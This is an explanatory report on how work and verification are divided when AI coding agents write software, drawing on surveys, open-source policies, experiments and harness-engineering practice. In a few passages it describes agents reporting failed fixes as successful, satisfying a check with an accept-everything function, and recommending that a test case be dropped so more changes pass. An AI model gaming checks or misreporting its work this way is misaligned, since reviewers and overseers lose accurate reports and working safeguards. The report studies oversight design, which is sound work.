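# Who checks the work when people set the goal and AI agents write the software

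## How the work is divided when an agent runs the coding loop

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results to complete a software task. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Earlier AI tools suggested code that a developer then copied into place. An agent changes the files itself and tries again when it finds errors, so a person can hand over a whole task and come back to a finished proposal. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, as Kanchwala reported in *Today, 75% Of All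 New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026). Both figures are self-reported.

Someone or something still has to check whether all that code does what it should. Who can do this, and when, depends on how the agent works.

### The agent loop

In the agent loop, the agent acts, observes the result and revises until it meets a stopping condition. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the version he works on at OpenAI. A program first assembles a prompt, which is the text the model receives. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools such as a command line, a note on which folders the agent may write to and which actions need permission, the user's standing instructions, and finally the user's request. The model then outputs either a tool request or a final message. If it outputs a tool request, the program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt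 and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times. The turn ends when the model outputs a message with no further tool request, and control returns to the user.

The agent's closing message ends the turn whether or not the code works, so an agent can report a successful repair and stop even when the repair has failed. Teams can set a stricter condition, such as sending the agent back until every test passes, but this relies on the tests, which someone also has to choose.

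Bolin uses "harness" for the program that runs the cycle. To discuss checking, this report uses the word in a wider sense, to mean the instructions, tools, tests and limits within which an agent works. A team that adds a test or forbids the agent to touch a certain folder has changed the harness, even though the model is the same. When several agents take part, "the executing agent" means the one that wrote the change under discussion.

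### A double invoice, from issue to merge

In an invented example, a shop's support desk opens an issue, which is an entry in the software team's task list. The desk writes only one line, saying that some customers get two invoices for one order.

That line is based on an intent, which is what the person who asked for the work wants the software to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Presumably the support desk wants customers to stop receiving bills they do not owe. A developer might turn this into acceptance criteria, the written conditions a change must meet to count as done, and write that one payment must produce exactly one invoice. If nobody does, the agent starts from the single line.

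The agent reads the issue, searches for the code that creates invoices, and finds a likely cause. The shop's payment provider sends a notification for each payment, and sends it again if the shop's server is slow to answer. The shop's code issues an invoice for every notification it receives.

Next, the agent plans the change. The code could block a second invoice for any order that already has one, or it could store each notification's identifier and ignore repeats. The agent picks the first option, which takes fewer lines, and edits the file. It also writes a test that delivers the same notification twice and checks that only one invoice is created, then runs it with all the older tests.

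The new test passes, but an old one fails. Some customers pay in instalments and should get an invoice for each, and the edit has blocked the second instalment. The agent reads this in the output. It can make the failure disappear by changing either its code or the old test. Suppose it changes the code and switches to the identifiers. Every test then passes, the model makes no more tool calls, and the agent stops.

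The agent finishes by opening a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase that stays open for checks and review until it merges. The pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds the software and runs its tests on each proposed change. The project may also have a merge gate, a rule that blocks a change from entering the main codebase until some condition is met, such as a passing CI run or a colleague's approval. After the merge, deployment releases the new code to customers.

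Verification means checking a change against a stated requirement or test, and the bug fix passes. Validation means deciding whether the result does what the person wanted, including what nobody wrote down, and the fix may well fail this check. If half of the complaints came from customers who pressed the payment button twice, the provider recorded two payments and sent two notifications with different identifiers. Those customers will still get two invoices, because the criterion requires one per payment, and the complaints will continue. Last month's wrong invoices are also still in customers' inboxes, and nobody specified in the issue whether to cancel them.

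### Who can take each decision

Getting from the complaint to the repaired shop requires six decisions: what counts as fixed, which plan to follow, which tests to rely on, when to stop, whether to merge and whether to deploy. A person, the executing agent or another agent can make each decision, or a fixed rule can determine it.

| Decision | A person | The executing agent | Another agent | A fixed rule |
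|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A billing manager writes the criteria | The agent infers them from the one-line issue | A triage agent drafts them from the complaints | An alert opens a standard issue whenever one order has two invoices |
| Plan | A developer approves it before any edit | The agent chooses and begins | A second model criticises the plan and picks one | A rule forbids changes to the payment database |
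| Tests | A developer writes the duplicate-notification test | The agent writes it after its own edit | A separate agent writes it from the issue alone | The existing test suite applies to every change |
| Stopping | A developer interrupts or accepts | The model stops asking for tools | A supervising agent sends unfinished work back | The loop ends when tests pass, or after twenty attempts |
| Merge | A colleague reads the change and approves | The agent merges its own pull request | A reviewing agent approves | The platform merges once CI passes |
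| Deployment | A release manager starts it | The agent runs the deployment command | A second agent watches a trial on a few customers and extends it | Every merge goes live at once |

Most teams will mix the columns, and the choice in one row affects how useful a choice in another is. If the executing agent infers the goal and also writes the only test of it, a passing CI run shows that the code matches the agent's own reading of the issue, not that customers get the right bills. In the invoice case, a test about instalments written years earlier happened to catch the faulty first repair. Without it, that repair would have reached the pull request with every check passing, and a person who became involved only then would have had to notice from the changed lines alone that instalments existed.

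Leaving a row unassigned in effect assigns it to the executing agent, because the loop runs without human instructions unless someone has arranged to give them. This applies to the goal, the plan, the tests and the decision about when to stop.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge, while engineers direct and review the work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a more unusual division, in which an operator without formal software training ran a production platform for a healthcare practice. The platform had scheduling, payroll and note-taking functions that she could not have programmed alone. She described each feature and approved or revised the proposed approach. One agent then wrote the code, the project's tests ran, and a separate agent that had not seen the development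 conversation reviewed the result. The change then went to staging, a private copy of the system where she could try it out, and nothing reached production without her explicit approval.

She kept the goal, the plan and the deployment, but did not read the code, which was never a realistic option for her. She could check only what showed on the screen. A page that behaved wrongly was easy to spot in staging, but she could not see directly whether a backup was usable. She could see the invoices, but a trial purchase on a fast test server would not show whether the invoice bug was fixed, because it produces one invoice either way. Ferris and Bonilla worked from two interviews with the operator and six months of project records. Their case shows that this division of work can run a working business system, but not that it produced fewer defects than another would have, and they do not claim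 that it did.

### How developers say they divide it

We can learn little about common practice from one operator. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) studied common practice in three steps. They first sorted each paragraph of what four established engineers had published in 2025 about their work with agents by who did what. They used the findings to design a survey of 19 activities, which they advertised through their own contacts and 21 LinkedIn groups and ran in August and September 2026. Finally, they analysed 154 free-text answers about how respondents would like to work with an agent.

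The survey collected 413 records, and the researchers kept 242 after removing people who had answered too few of the central questions, given the same answer throughout or failed an attention check. Of those 242, 171 count as users of coding agents. The researchers state that the sample does not represent any particular population. 63% of those who named a country work in Germany, and many respondents are heavy users of AI tools. German and other respondents gave similar answers, with averages that differed by at most about a third of a point on a five-point scale, so the results are unlikely to be peculiar to Germany. The more obvious worry remains that people who volunteer for a survey on coding agents may think differently from those who don't.

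Among the agent users, 86% said the human alone or mainly the human should make the final judgment that a change is ready to ship. The figure was 83% for deciding what a task must achieve, and 73% for defining what counts as evidence that a change works. Most (66%) gave implementation, together with checking by tests and similar tools, mainly or wholly to the agent. They were divided on who should review a change for gaps, risks and problems: 36% would leave this mostly to the human, 36% mostly to the agent, and 28% to both about equally. The 69 non-users leaned further towards the human on nearly every activity, and 51% of them wanted review left mostly to the human.

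These answers show who respondents think *should* do the work, not what they do when they are busy and have many pull requests open. The gap could be large for human judgment before shipping, because it is easy to endorse.

The 2025 writings come closer to describing habits, though only those of four people, and two of them differ sharply. Armin Ronacher, who wrote about building production infrastructure with agents, divides the work into pieces the size of one pull request so that he can review them. He uses Codex as a code reviewer, but in September 2025 he wrote, "I still review every line". Peter Steinberger, who runs three to eight agents in parallel, wrote that he no longer reads much code. He watches it stream past, looks at key parts, and relies on knowing how the components fit together. He tries several changes at once by clicking through the running program, and has the agent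 write tests for the bigger ones. He experimented with pull requests but went back to having agents commit their own changes, mostly in one shared folder, because it was faster.

Someone following Ronacher's habits would read the changed lines in the invoice bug fix before merging them. Someone with Steinberger's habits would check the running shop, without a pull request to review first. Ververs and colleagues class both men as owners of the outcome, Ronacher because he treats each line as his responsibility and Steinberger because he looks after the architecture. Classing Steinberger as an owner is their interpretation, and readers who think ownership requires reading the code will not accept it. Both accounts also predate most of the agents in use in 2026, so either man may work differently now.

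The preferred division also varies with the task. The survey described two ways of working: a clean division of labour, with results to inspect at the handover, and continuous joint work. For an unfamiliar part of a system with subtle requirements, 78% of agent users leaned towards joint work, compared with 34% for a familiar change that is easy to check. This is sensible, but it depends on people knowing in advance which kind of task they have, and the invoice bug looks like a familiar change until the instalment test fails.

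Most of these developers want a person to make the final decision before shipping, but they disagree about what that person should examine before deciding. Six percent would leave the decision mainly or wholly to the agent. There are three competing views of who should check the work. The first is that a person should inspect and approve every change before it merges, because only someone who has looked at the change can judge it and answer for it. The second puts people "on the loop", where they design and correct the checks while the agent runs the cycle, but no longer read each change. The third is that agents should validate and merge the work themselves, while people set the goals and step in for exceptions.

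## The case for a person approving every change

Some of the clearest statements of this view come from open-source maintainers, who look after a project's code and decide which proposed changes to accept. They are often volunteers, and the changes often come from strangers. Once agents could produce a plausible pull request in minutes, many maintainers wrote down what they expected from the person sending it.

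People who want a person to approve every change argue that someone must be answerable for each one, and that this person can only answer for a change if they understand it. They also argue that if the submitter skips the checking, the reviewer has to do it instead.

### What the projects ask for

In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (May 2026), Hora and Robbes counted how many popular projects had such rules. They took the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity. They excluded copies of other projects and those with fewer than 100 commits (saved changes) or none in 2026. They searched the contribution guidelines for terms such as "LLM" and "AI agents", read the 158 that matched, and dropped 45 that set no rules for contributors, for instance because AI was the project's subject. Adding the projects that keep a separate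 AI policy file brought the total to 118 policies.

Of these, 92 allow AI-assisted contributions and 26 discourage them. Sixty require contributors to disclose that they used AI, and 88 (74%) require human oversight of the contribution. The search found no AI policy in the other 882 projects, so those 88 are a small share of all the projects searched.

The two categories are also fairly loose. Hora and Robbes list Electron under required disclosure, though its maintainers only "encourage" it. The duties among the 88 differ greatly in how much they demand. Storybook's maintainers want a real person behind every pull request, which someone could satisfy without reading much. The maintainers of Selenium, a tool for testing websites, ask for far more: "You must read, review, and understand all AI-assisted output before requesting review." The maintainers of LlamaIndex, a library for connecting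 language models to data, mainly stress that they "hold human developers accountable for their changes".

The maintainers of uv, which installs Python packages, require "a human in the loop who understands the work produced by AI" and add, "We do not allow autonomous agents." These are separate rules. The first requires a person to review a change before it is submitted, and the second bars agents from acting on their own. Suppose an agent noticed the double-invoice bug overnight, fixed it correctly and opened a pull request on its own. If the project required only review, a developer could read the fix in the morning and take it forward. Under the ban, the project would reject the pull request however good the code was, because no person had decided to send it. But the ban alone may not ensure review, since someone who asks an agent for a fix and submits it unread has arguably not let the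 agent act autonomously.

Both kinds of rule persisted through the summer. In September, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, extended the search to 2,000 repositories and 36 well-known projects and organisations, and classified 281 policies. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. A high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or being able to explain the change, is required by 67.3%, and only three policies accept a low level. The drop from 74% to 67% probably means little, because the sample, the search and the categories all changed between the two studies.

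Some projects have relaxed their rules on AI contributions, while others have tightened them. Hora and colleagues found that the maintainers of NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, had replaced their ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for agents. Another project revised its policy to forbid agents from interacting with the repository at all. The programming language Zig and the video downloader yt-dlp ban AI from every kind of contribution. PocketBase's maintainers blamed "recent LLM spam" when they temporarily closed pull requests to everyone except existing collaborators. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) also lists the web browser Ladybird, which no longer takes pull requests from non-maintainers, and tldraw and Flue, which reportedly close outside pull requests automatically. Ladybird's guide does not establish that AI was the only cause.

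A complete ban on AI-written code goes further than requiring a person to approve every change, since it excludes even code that a person has read line by line. But the people who impose bans often give the same reasons as those who only demand review.

### Someone has to answer for the change

The first reason is accountability. Mastodon's maintainers write, "The human contributor is the sole party responsible for the contribution." At uv, contributors are responsible for what they publish and maintainers for what they merge and release, so two people answer for each accepted change. In the September sample, 43.4% of policies make the contributor accountable. The rest don't address accountability.

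A project can ask a person months later why they chose one fix over another, and it can stop working with them if the answer is bad. An agent has no reputation to lose. Many projects also use the Developer Certificate of Origin, a legal statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. A person has to make that statement, and it is hard to do so honestly without knowing where the code came from.

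Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, collected the reasons maintainers give across 209 projects. Forty-two prohibit AI contributions and 34 regulate them. Most of the rest allow them, and the researchers found no stated reasons among those that do. Of the 42 projects with bans, 15 cite this certificate or authorship more generally, and 24 cite copyright and licensing. About half of the projects come from a volunteer-made list that includes many bans, so these counts show which reasons recur but not how common bans are.

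However, a person can answer for software without reading its code. The healthcare operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study approved every release without doing so, and people in business routinely answer for work they have not inspected. People who hold that someone must also inspect the code need to argue that answering for software without understanding it is an empty promise.

### Why the answerable person has to understand it

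The maintainers at SciActive make that link in their Human Contribution Policy, writing that users have an "implicit trust that the maintainers of the project understand the code". Robles and German found that all 34 projects that regulate AI demand that contributors understand what they submit. Ghostty, a terminal program, has one of the bluntest versions, telling people who can't explain their changes without AI tools not to contribute. One exception is gemini-voyager, a small project whose policy tells contributors that they need not fully understand every line an agent produced.

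Reviewers have always read code they did not write, but at least the author knew it from having written it. When an agent writes the code, the person submitting it may know it only from reading it, if they read it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much understanding they lose.

The researchers recruited 59 computer science students at two US colleges and kept the 54 who passed the attention checks. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column. The researchers randomly gave each student one of two assistants, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly and showed each edit for the student to accept or reject. The other was a chatbot that could not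 see the student's code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so the student had to write or adapt the code by hand. The researchers did not tell the students that they would have to answer questions afterward.

The agent users finished faster and met more of the 15 requirements. All students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions.

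| Question type | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and functions appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give about 50% in the second row, so many agent users could barely recognise the code they had just handed in. It matters more to a maintainer that contributors understand the purpose of their code, and agent users were 23 points behind on that. It matters at least as much that they can predict the effect of a change, and the groups were level there. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding the code.

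In a final task, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their own game. This time everyone had only the chatbot. The agent users did about as well as the others, with an estimated difference of 4 percentage points and a margin of roughly 20 points either way. In the researchers' statistical model, agent users gained about 18 points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. The model is suggestive at most, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random but could not do the same for how well students understood their code.

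The experiment partly supports this view. It tested what people do by default, whereas Selenium requires its contributors to read changes. Reading did seem to help. The seven agent users who accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, against 62% for the six who let edits through by typing the next request. But the careful readers also knew more about web programming beforehand, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. The participants were students with a small task, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the results may not carry over to experienced developers using current agents. A better agent would probably increase the early gain, but there is less reason to expect it to make an unread change easier to understand.

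The students realised they understood less but still preferred the agent. For those who think a person should approve every change, this is a reason to require reading the changes rather than just recommend it.

### Who pays when the submitter skips the checking

Before AI tools, writing a pull request took enough work to discourage most people who were not serious. Ghostty's maintainers call this "natural effort-based backpressure" and write that agents have eliminated it. The maintainer of XScreenSaver writes, "If you didn't bother writing it, I'm not going to bother reading it." Robles and German found that 34 of the 42 projects that prohibit AI contributions, and 30 of the 34 that regulate them, give the burden on maintainers as a reason.

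Zig's maintainers treat the review of a newcomer's first pull request as a long-term investment, because a newcomer who learns from the comments may become a trusted contributor. If the newcomer passes the comments to a model and pastes back the result, the reviewer has spent the same time without training anyone, even if the code is correct. LLVM's maintainers have a similar worry and forbid AI tools on issues marked as good first tasks.

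Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. They recruited respondents by writing to people who had reviewed code in projects where agents open pull requests and to developers on established projects, and by advertising on LinkedIn. About 78% had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they took to be substantially AI-written. A similar share said that they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, though this is their impression rather than a measured increase.

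Respondents rated how willing they would be to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation if the change had passed CI, first for a human author and then for an AI. For all eight, they were less willing to accept the change from an AI. For documentation, the share likely to accept fell from 85% to 67%. The largest fall, from 52% to 20%, was for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. This makes sense, since passing tests cannot show that nothing else changed, and the reviewer has to rely on the author's word. Few respondents would accept an unexplained change to security-sensitive code from either a human (8%) or an AI (5%).

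The human version always came first, and the AI version's wording drew more attention to the need for an explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship alone.

Respondents mostly objected to pull requests that had not been prepared for review. Asked what would make them postpone or skip an AI-written pull request, 65% chose a vague or generic AI-generated description, 51% chose a very large change that nobody had split up, and 51% chose missing tests for changed behaviour. The researchers call this "reviewability debt", the work a reviewer inherits when a pull request looks finished but its purpose, testing or ownership is unresolved. One respondent complained of submissions where the AI "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Nobody timed any reviews, so the survey shows that reviewers feel work is shifting to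 them, but not how much.

The argument that maintainers' time is scarce supports a duty on submitters more directly than a duty on maintainers, because requiring a maintainer to read every change takes up more of that time. To limit this, many projects screen changes before review. Ghostty's maintainers, for example, ask that each pull request relate to an issue they have already accepted.

### Whether anyone can tell that the submitter understood

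The main objection is that a project can require contributors to understand their changes but can't observe whether they do. A contributor can declare "I have reviewed this" with one click. Robles and German point out that a contributor can have AI write the code, the description, the tests and the replies to the reviewer. Those replies may well read better than the replies of someone who understood the change but writes poor English.

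Maintainers have tried to keep AI out of at least the discussion. In the September sample, 27.8% of policies forbid AI in comments and discussions, twice the share that permits it, and some of the projects that forbid it accept AI-written code. But nobody can see who wrote a comment either, so the same problem remains. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, use their contribution guide to tell autonomous agents to stop and remove the project from their list of targets, which works only if the agents read the guide and comply.

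Supporters of this view reply that a named person can still be questioned and refused. The reviewer of the invoice fix could ask what happens to a customer who pays in instalments, or why the code stores notification identifiers. If the answers are poor, the reviewer can close the pull request, and if it keeps happening, the project can block the account. Projects use these powers, or at least threaten to. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI submissions in the policies, of which 91 were closing pull requests and 39 were banning or blocking users. Ghostty's maintainers also keep a public list of people who send bad AI work, which other projects may consult.

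Reviewers seem to favor questioning contributors. When Rahman and colleagues asked how they would handle a newcomer's suspected throwaway AI submission, 56% said they would ask the contributor to demonstrate understanding before review. Only 13% would simply close pull requests that looked like unmodified AI output. When judging credibility, 82% gave high weight to a professional response to the first feedback, and 23% to an active GitHub profile.

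The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the question asked and the person answering. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, questions about the effect of a change did not distinguish students who had written their code from those who had delegated it. Questions about purpose did, but the students could not look at their full code or ask an agent, and a contributor answering in a comment thread can do both. A live conversation would be a better test, but few volunteers have time for one with every stranger. The students' ratings of their own understanding tracked their scores, so an honest contributor can probably tell when they are not ready to submit. The threat of refusal matters to a dishonest contributor only if they care about their reputation. An employee or a long-standing contributor has something to lose, while someone with a new account can open another.

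Some maintainers seem to accept this. Robles and German found five projects, including Ghostty and the data library Polars, that allow exemptions from their AI rules for trusted contributors, such as their own maintainers, on the grounds that these people have already shown good judgment. Someone else may still review their changes, but the project does not ask them to prove each time that they understand what they are submitting.

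## The case for people building the checks instead of reading every change

Projects that exempt trusted contributors from their AI rules rely on knowing where a change came from. People who favour working "on the loop" would trust agents in a similar way, once a team has built a process that catches the agents' usual mistakes.

### The why loop and the how loop

Kief Morris (2026), of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, separates two cycles in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*. The "why loop" turns an idea into working software and revises the idea as people learn from the result. The "how loop" produces the code, tests and designs needed along the way. It contains smaller loops, from an outer one that delivers a feature to an innermost one that writes and tests code. In the invoice example, deciding that customers should stop getting bills they do not owe is part of the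 why loop, while choosing to store notification identifiers is part of the how loop.

In Morris's account people always run the why loop, because they are the ones who want the software. He describes three places for them in the how loop:

- **Outside the loop**, they state the outcome and leave the rest to agents, which many people call "vibe coding".
- **In the loop**, they act as gatekeepers where agents generate code, often inspecting every line.
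- **On the loop**, they design the how loop, and agents run it.

Morris accepts that users don't care whether code is tidy, but he opposes leaving the code entirely to agents because they work faster and get stuck less often when it is well structured, which saves time and money. He also opposes having people inspect every change, because agents write code faster than people can inspect it. He compares this to the days when developers handed finished code to a separate testing team, before they found it quicker to run tests as they worked. He concedes that a developer can sometimes fix in seconds what an agent keeps failing to repair. His argument is about where human time does the most good, and he offers no measurements to support it.

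The two approaches differ most when someone dislikes what the agent produced. A reviewer in the loop corrects the code or tells the agent to correct it, while a reviewer on the loop changes the harness so that the next result comes out right.

### A missing input check

Suppose an agent adds forms to the invented shop and repeatedly leaves out checks on what customers type. In March its order form accepts a quantity of −3, and the shop issues an invoice for a negative amount. A reviewer adds the missing check. The agent makes the same mistake in the gift card form in April and the returns form in May. Each correction takes five minutes but doesn't make the agent any less likely to repeat the mistake.

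A team on the loop would make three changes to the harness:

1. It adds a lint rule. A linter is a program that searches code for suspect patterns without running it, and the new rule flags any form that uses a customer's input before validating it.
2. It rewrites the error message. Instead of only naming the faulty line, the message now instructs the agent to list the allowed values for each field, reject everything else, and ask a person if the issue sets no limit.
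3. It adds a test that submits bad values to every form, such as an empty field or a negative quantity, and passes only if the shop refuses them all.

The next time the agent leaves out validation, the linter fails while the agent is still working. The error message goes into the agent's prompt, the agent adds the validation, and the linter and the test run again. Nobody has to notice the omission. The rule also flags older forms that lack validation, including any that people wrote.

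The test is needed because the linter can only confirm that some validation happens, and an agent could satisfy it with a function that accepts everything. But an order for 10,000 mugs would pass both checks, because nobody has decided whether the shop takes orders that large.

Whenever an agent makes a mistake, Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of Ghostty, tries to build something that prevents it from happening again. He calls this practice "harness engineering" in *My AI Adoption Journey* (Hashimoto, 2026). He says that each line of Ghostty's instruction file for agents responds to a specific bad behaviour, and that the file almost completely resolved those behaviours. Ghostty shows that a project can improve the harness for its own agents and still demand understanding from outside contributors.

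Building a rule takes longer than making a five-minute correction, so it is worthwhile only if the mistake would have recurred. Hashimoto builds one after any mistake, while Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer who works with Morris at Thoughtworks, waits until an issue has happened several times.

### What a harness contains

In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Böckeler divides a harness into "guides", which steer the agent before it acts, and "sensors", which check the result so that the agent can correct itself. Both are needed, because without sensors nobody finds out whether the guides worked, and without guides the agent keeps making and repairing the same mistakes. She also separates fixed programs, which are fast and give reliable results, from tools that depend on a language model's judgment.

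| | Fixed program | Language model's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance before the work | A script that converts old code to a new format | An instruction file with the team's conventions |
| Checks after the work | Tests, type checks and lint rules | A reviewing agent with written criteria |

Checks written as fixed programs take little enough compute to run on every change. Reviews by a model take more and may give different answers each time, so a team might save the more thorough ones for later stages.

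Böckeler tried this when she rebuilt an internal dashboard with AI, as described in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026). She gave the agent hardly any written guidance, to see how far the checks alone would take it. Her lint messages allowed it to raise a limit slightly if it judged that rewriting the code was unnecessary or impossible. It often raised the limit on complexity (the number of possible paths through a function), but not other limits. She later found that complexity was the only rule she had written no guidance for, so the agent had no instruction to make exceptions rarely. This suggests that the wording of an error message matters, though the evidence comes from one developer and one application.

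The dashboard also shows what such checks can miss. A model later reviewed the code and found the same logic repeated in three parts of the program, and login code where a developer might overlook it. A change to how users pick dates had touched more than 40 files. These problems had built up while the lint rules and tests were running.

Others have reported larger effects. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agent Harness Engineering* that Viv Trivedy's team moved a coding agent from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of test tasks, by changing only the harness. This is good evidence that a harness affects how many tasks an agent completes, but much weaker evidence about whether a team can safely stop reading the code.

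### Constraints, sampling, audit and ownership

Addy Osmani, an engineer and author, agrees with Morris that people should leave the innermost loop. *Own the Outer Loop* (Osmani, 2026) gives them four jobs instead. They set *constraints*, such as which parts of the system an agent may change and what must always remain true. They choose a *sample* of the output to review. They decide what evidence to keep for an *audit*, since an agent that works for hours makes many decisions that nobody records. They also take *ownership*, which means deciding whether a change ships and being able to explain why it was safe and what they will do if it was not.

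The last job is meant to satisfy the demand that a person answer for each change, but whether it does will depend partly on the employer. In Software Engineering Radio's *Birgitta Boeckeler on Harness Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), Boeckeler describes organisations that push developers to produce more with AI and then blame them when something breaks. She thinks people must be accountable, but that employers should then give them the time and incentives to do the job properly. A developer who has to deliver 50 pull requests a week probably won't explain any of them well.

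To decide how much to review, Böckeler asks how likely the agent is to be wrong, how much damage an error would do, and how easily she would notice it. A team at the invented shop might apply her questions like this:

| Change | Chance of error | Damage | Would anyone notice? | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a help page | Low | Low | Yes, on the page | One change in twenty |
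| Add a field to the order form | Moderate | Moderate | Usually, through the input test | The changed tests, then the form itself |
| Reorganise the invoice code | High, because the old code is tangled | High | Perhaps not for months | Every line |

The ratings are judgments, and Böckeler says no table lists them. They should change as the harness improves. Before the team added its input test, a customer might have been the first to notice a bad order form, so the second row would have required a full reading. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, would also count the agent's track record on similar work. Böckeler suggests looking at how many other files depend on the changed one, because an error in a widely used file can spread further.

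Meta has automated part of this sorting with a system called RADAR. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), a language model compares each change with lists of safe and risky signals. A change can skip human review only if the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10 for everything in it. This rule is cautious, but someone still has to measure how often the model is wrong, because a confidence of 8 out of 10 does not mean that it is wrong about two changes in ten.

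The main danger of sorting changes by risk is that some will be rated wrongly. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes separate lanes for low-risk and high-risk changes, and warns that a high-risk change in the wrong lane could bypass the review it needs. A team that reads only the changes it considers risky would be slow to discover such errors, so it should also read some changes at random, including ones rated safe.

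Thoughtworks' *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding* suggests a weekly routine called "Go See", borrowed from factory management, in which a developer picks three complex pull requests at random and reviews them in depth. Suppose agents open 100 complex pull requests a week and 20 contain the same flaw. A random three will include at least one of them about 49% of the time, so the developer will probably see the flaw within a few weeks. If only two contain it, the chance falls to about 6% a week. Random reading is therefore useful mainly for finding flaws that agents repeat often. To catch a rare, serious mistake, the team has to rely on its risk ratings and checks. The routine would also miss a dangerous change that looks simple, because it covers only complex pull requests.

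### Failures that nobody sees

Teams can only improve a harness in response to failures they notice, and Böckeler writes that neither fixed programs nor models reliably catch a misdiagnosed bug, an unnecessary feature or a misunderstood instruction. Most people she sees giving agents a lot of freedom rely on a written specification, tests that the AI wrote and some manual testing. She doesn't think this is good enough yet to justify less supervision. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) had already noticed that OpenAI's account of building a product without hand-typed code left out how the team verified the product's behaviour.

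The invoice fix is a failure of this kind. The code is tidy and every test passes, but customers who press the payment button twice still get two invoices. Morris suggests feeding data from the running system back into the loop, and an alert for two invoices on one order within a minute would expose the problem. But someone would have to think of that alert first, and some customers would already have the wrong bills by the time it went off. A fault that leaks personal data may not produce any unusual figures.

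A check that never fails is also hard to interpret. The agent's work may be good, or the check may be useless, and Böckeler says she would grow suspicious of a pipeline that always passes. One way to find out is mutation testing, in which a tool plants small errors in the code and runs the tests to see whether any fail. In one file of her dashboard, the tests executed every statement but missed 13 planted errors. A team could test its lint rule the same way by planting a form with no input check. This would show whether the rule works, but not which other rules the team needs.

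### Whether people still know the code

Someone has to understand the system to think of the missing rules. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, describes how quickly that understanding can fade. He merged a feature for marking favourites that an agent had built in his own repository, because the tests passed and it seemed fine in the browser. A few days later he wanted to change what happened when a user tapped the icon, and found he could not explain how the feature worked. He also cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which engineers who used AI to write code scored 50% on a comprehension quiz, against 67% for those who did not. This is consistent with the gap Balepur and colleagues found among students.

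Proponents do not deny this. The Thoughtworks article on cybernetics, the study of control in complex systems, cites a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Engineers form their first model by designing the harness, but the agents' behaviour may drift from it. The weekly reading is supposed to correct the engineer's model as well as the code. Another Thoughtworks article recommends that teams regularly read agent-written code together, to understand the system rather than to find bugs. Hashimoto keeps his skills up by working on something else by hand while an agent runs, though he accepts that he learns less about the tasks he delegates.

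These habits seem sensible for experienced engineers, but they use up some of the time the approach was meant to save, and none of these writers offers evidence on how much reading is enough. Newcomers are a harder problem, because the people who now write good lint rules learned what goes wrong by writing and reviewing code for years, and a junior developer who starts on the loop will not have done that. Hashimoto says this worries him deeply, and the cybernetics article ends with the question of how to preserve the necessary skills.

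### When agents improve the harness too

Morris expects people to hand over much of the work on the harness as well. Agents would examine test results, production data and commercial results, then recommend improvements. At first, a person would discuss each recommendation and have an agent carry it out. Later, agents would add their recommendations to the team's task list and score them for risk, cost and benefit. The team might then let those with certain scores take effect without anyone's approval.

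At that stage people may read neither the code nor the changes to its checks. They still set the goals, choose the data that agents use to judge results, decide which scores need no approval, and see whether the software does what they wanted. But the agents produce the scores, so the approval rule works only as well as they score. Some harmful recommendations would look like improvements. If the shop's input test often delays work, an agent could recommend dropping the case with the negative quantity. More changes would then pass and the figures would improve, but a change that let customers order −3 mugs could go unnoticed until someone placed such an order.

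Morris concedes that this could look a lot like having no humans in the loop. He suspects that it will happen for standard work that teams do often, once further improvements bring little benefit. He answers that people will have engineered the loop first and gained confidence in it in stages, so they should get robust systems rather than the good-enough, one-off solutions that vibe coding gives them. Osmani answers that someone still decides which signals to trust and when there is enough evidence to ship.

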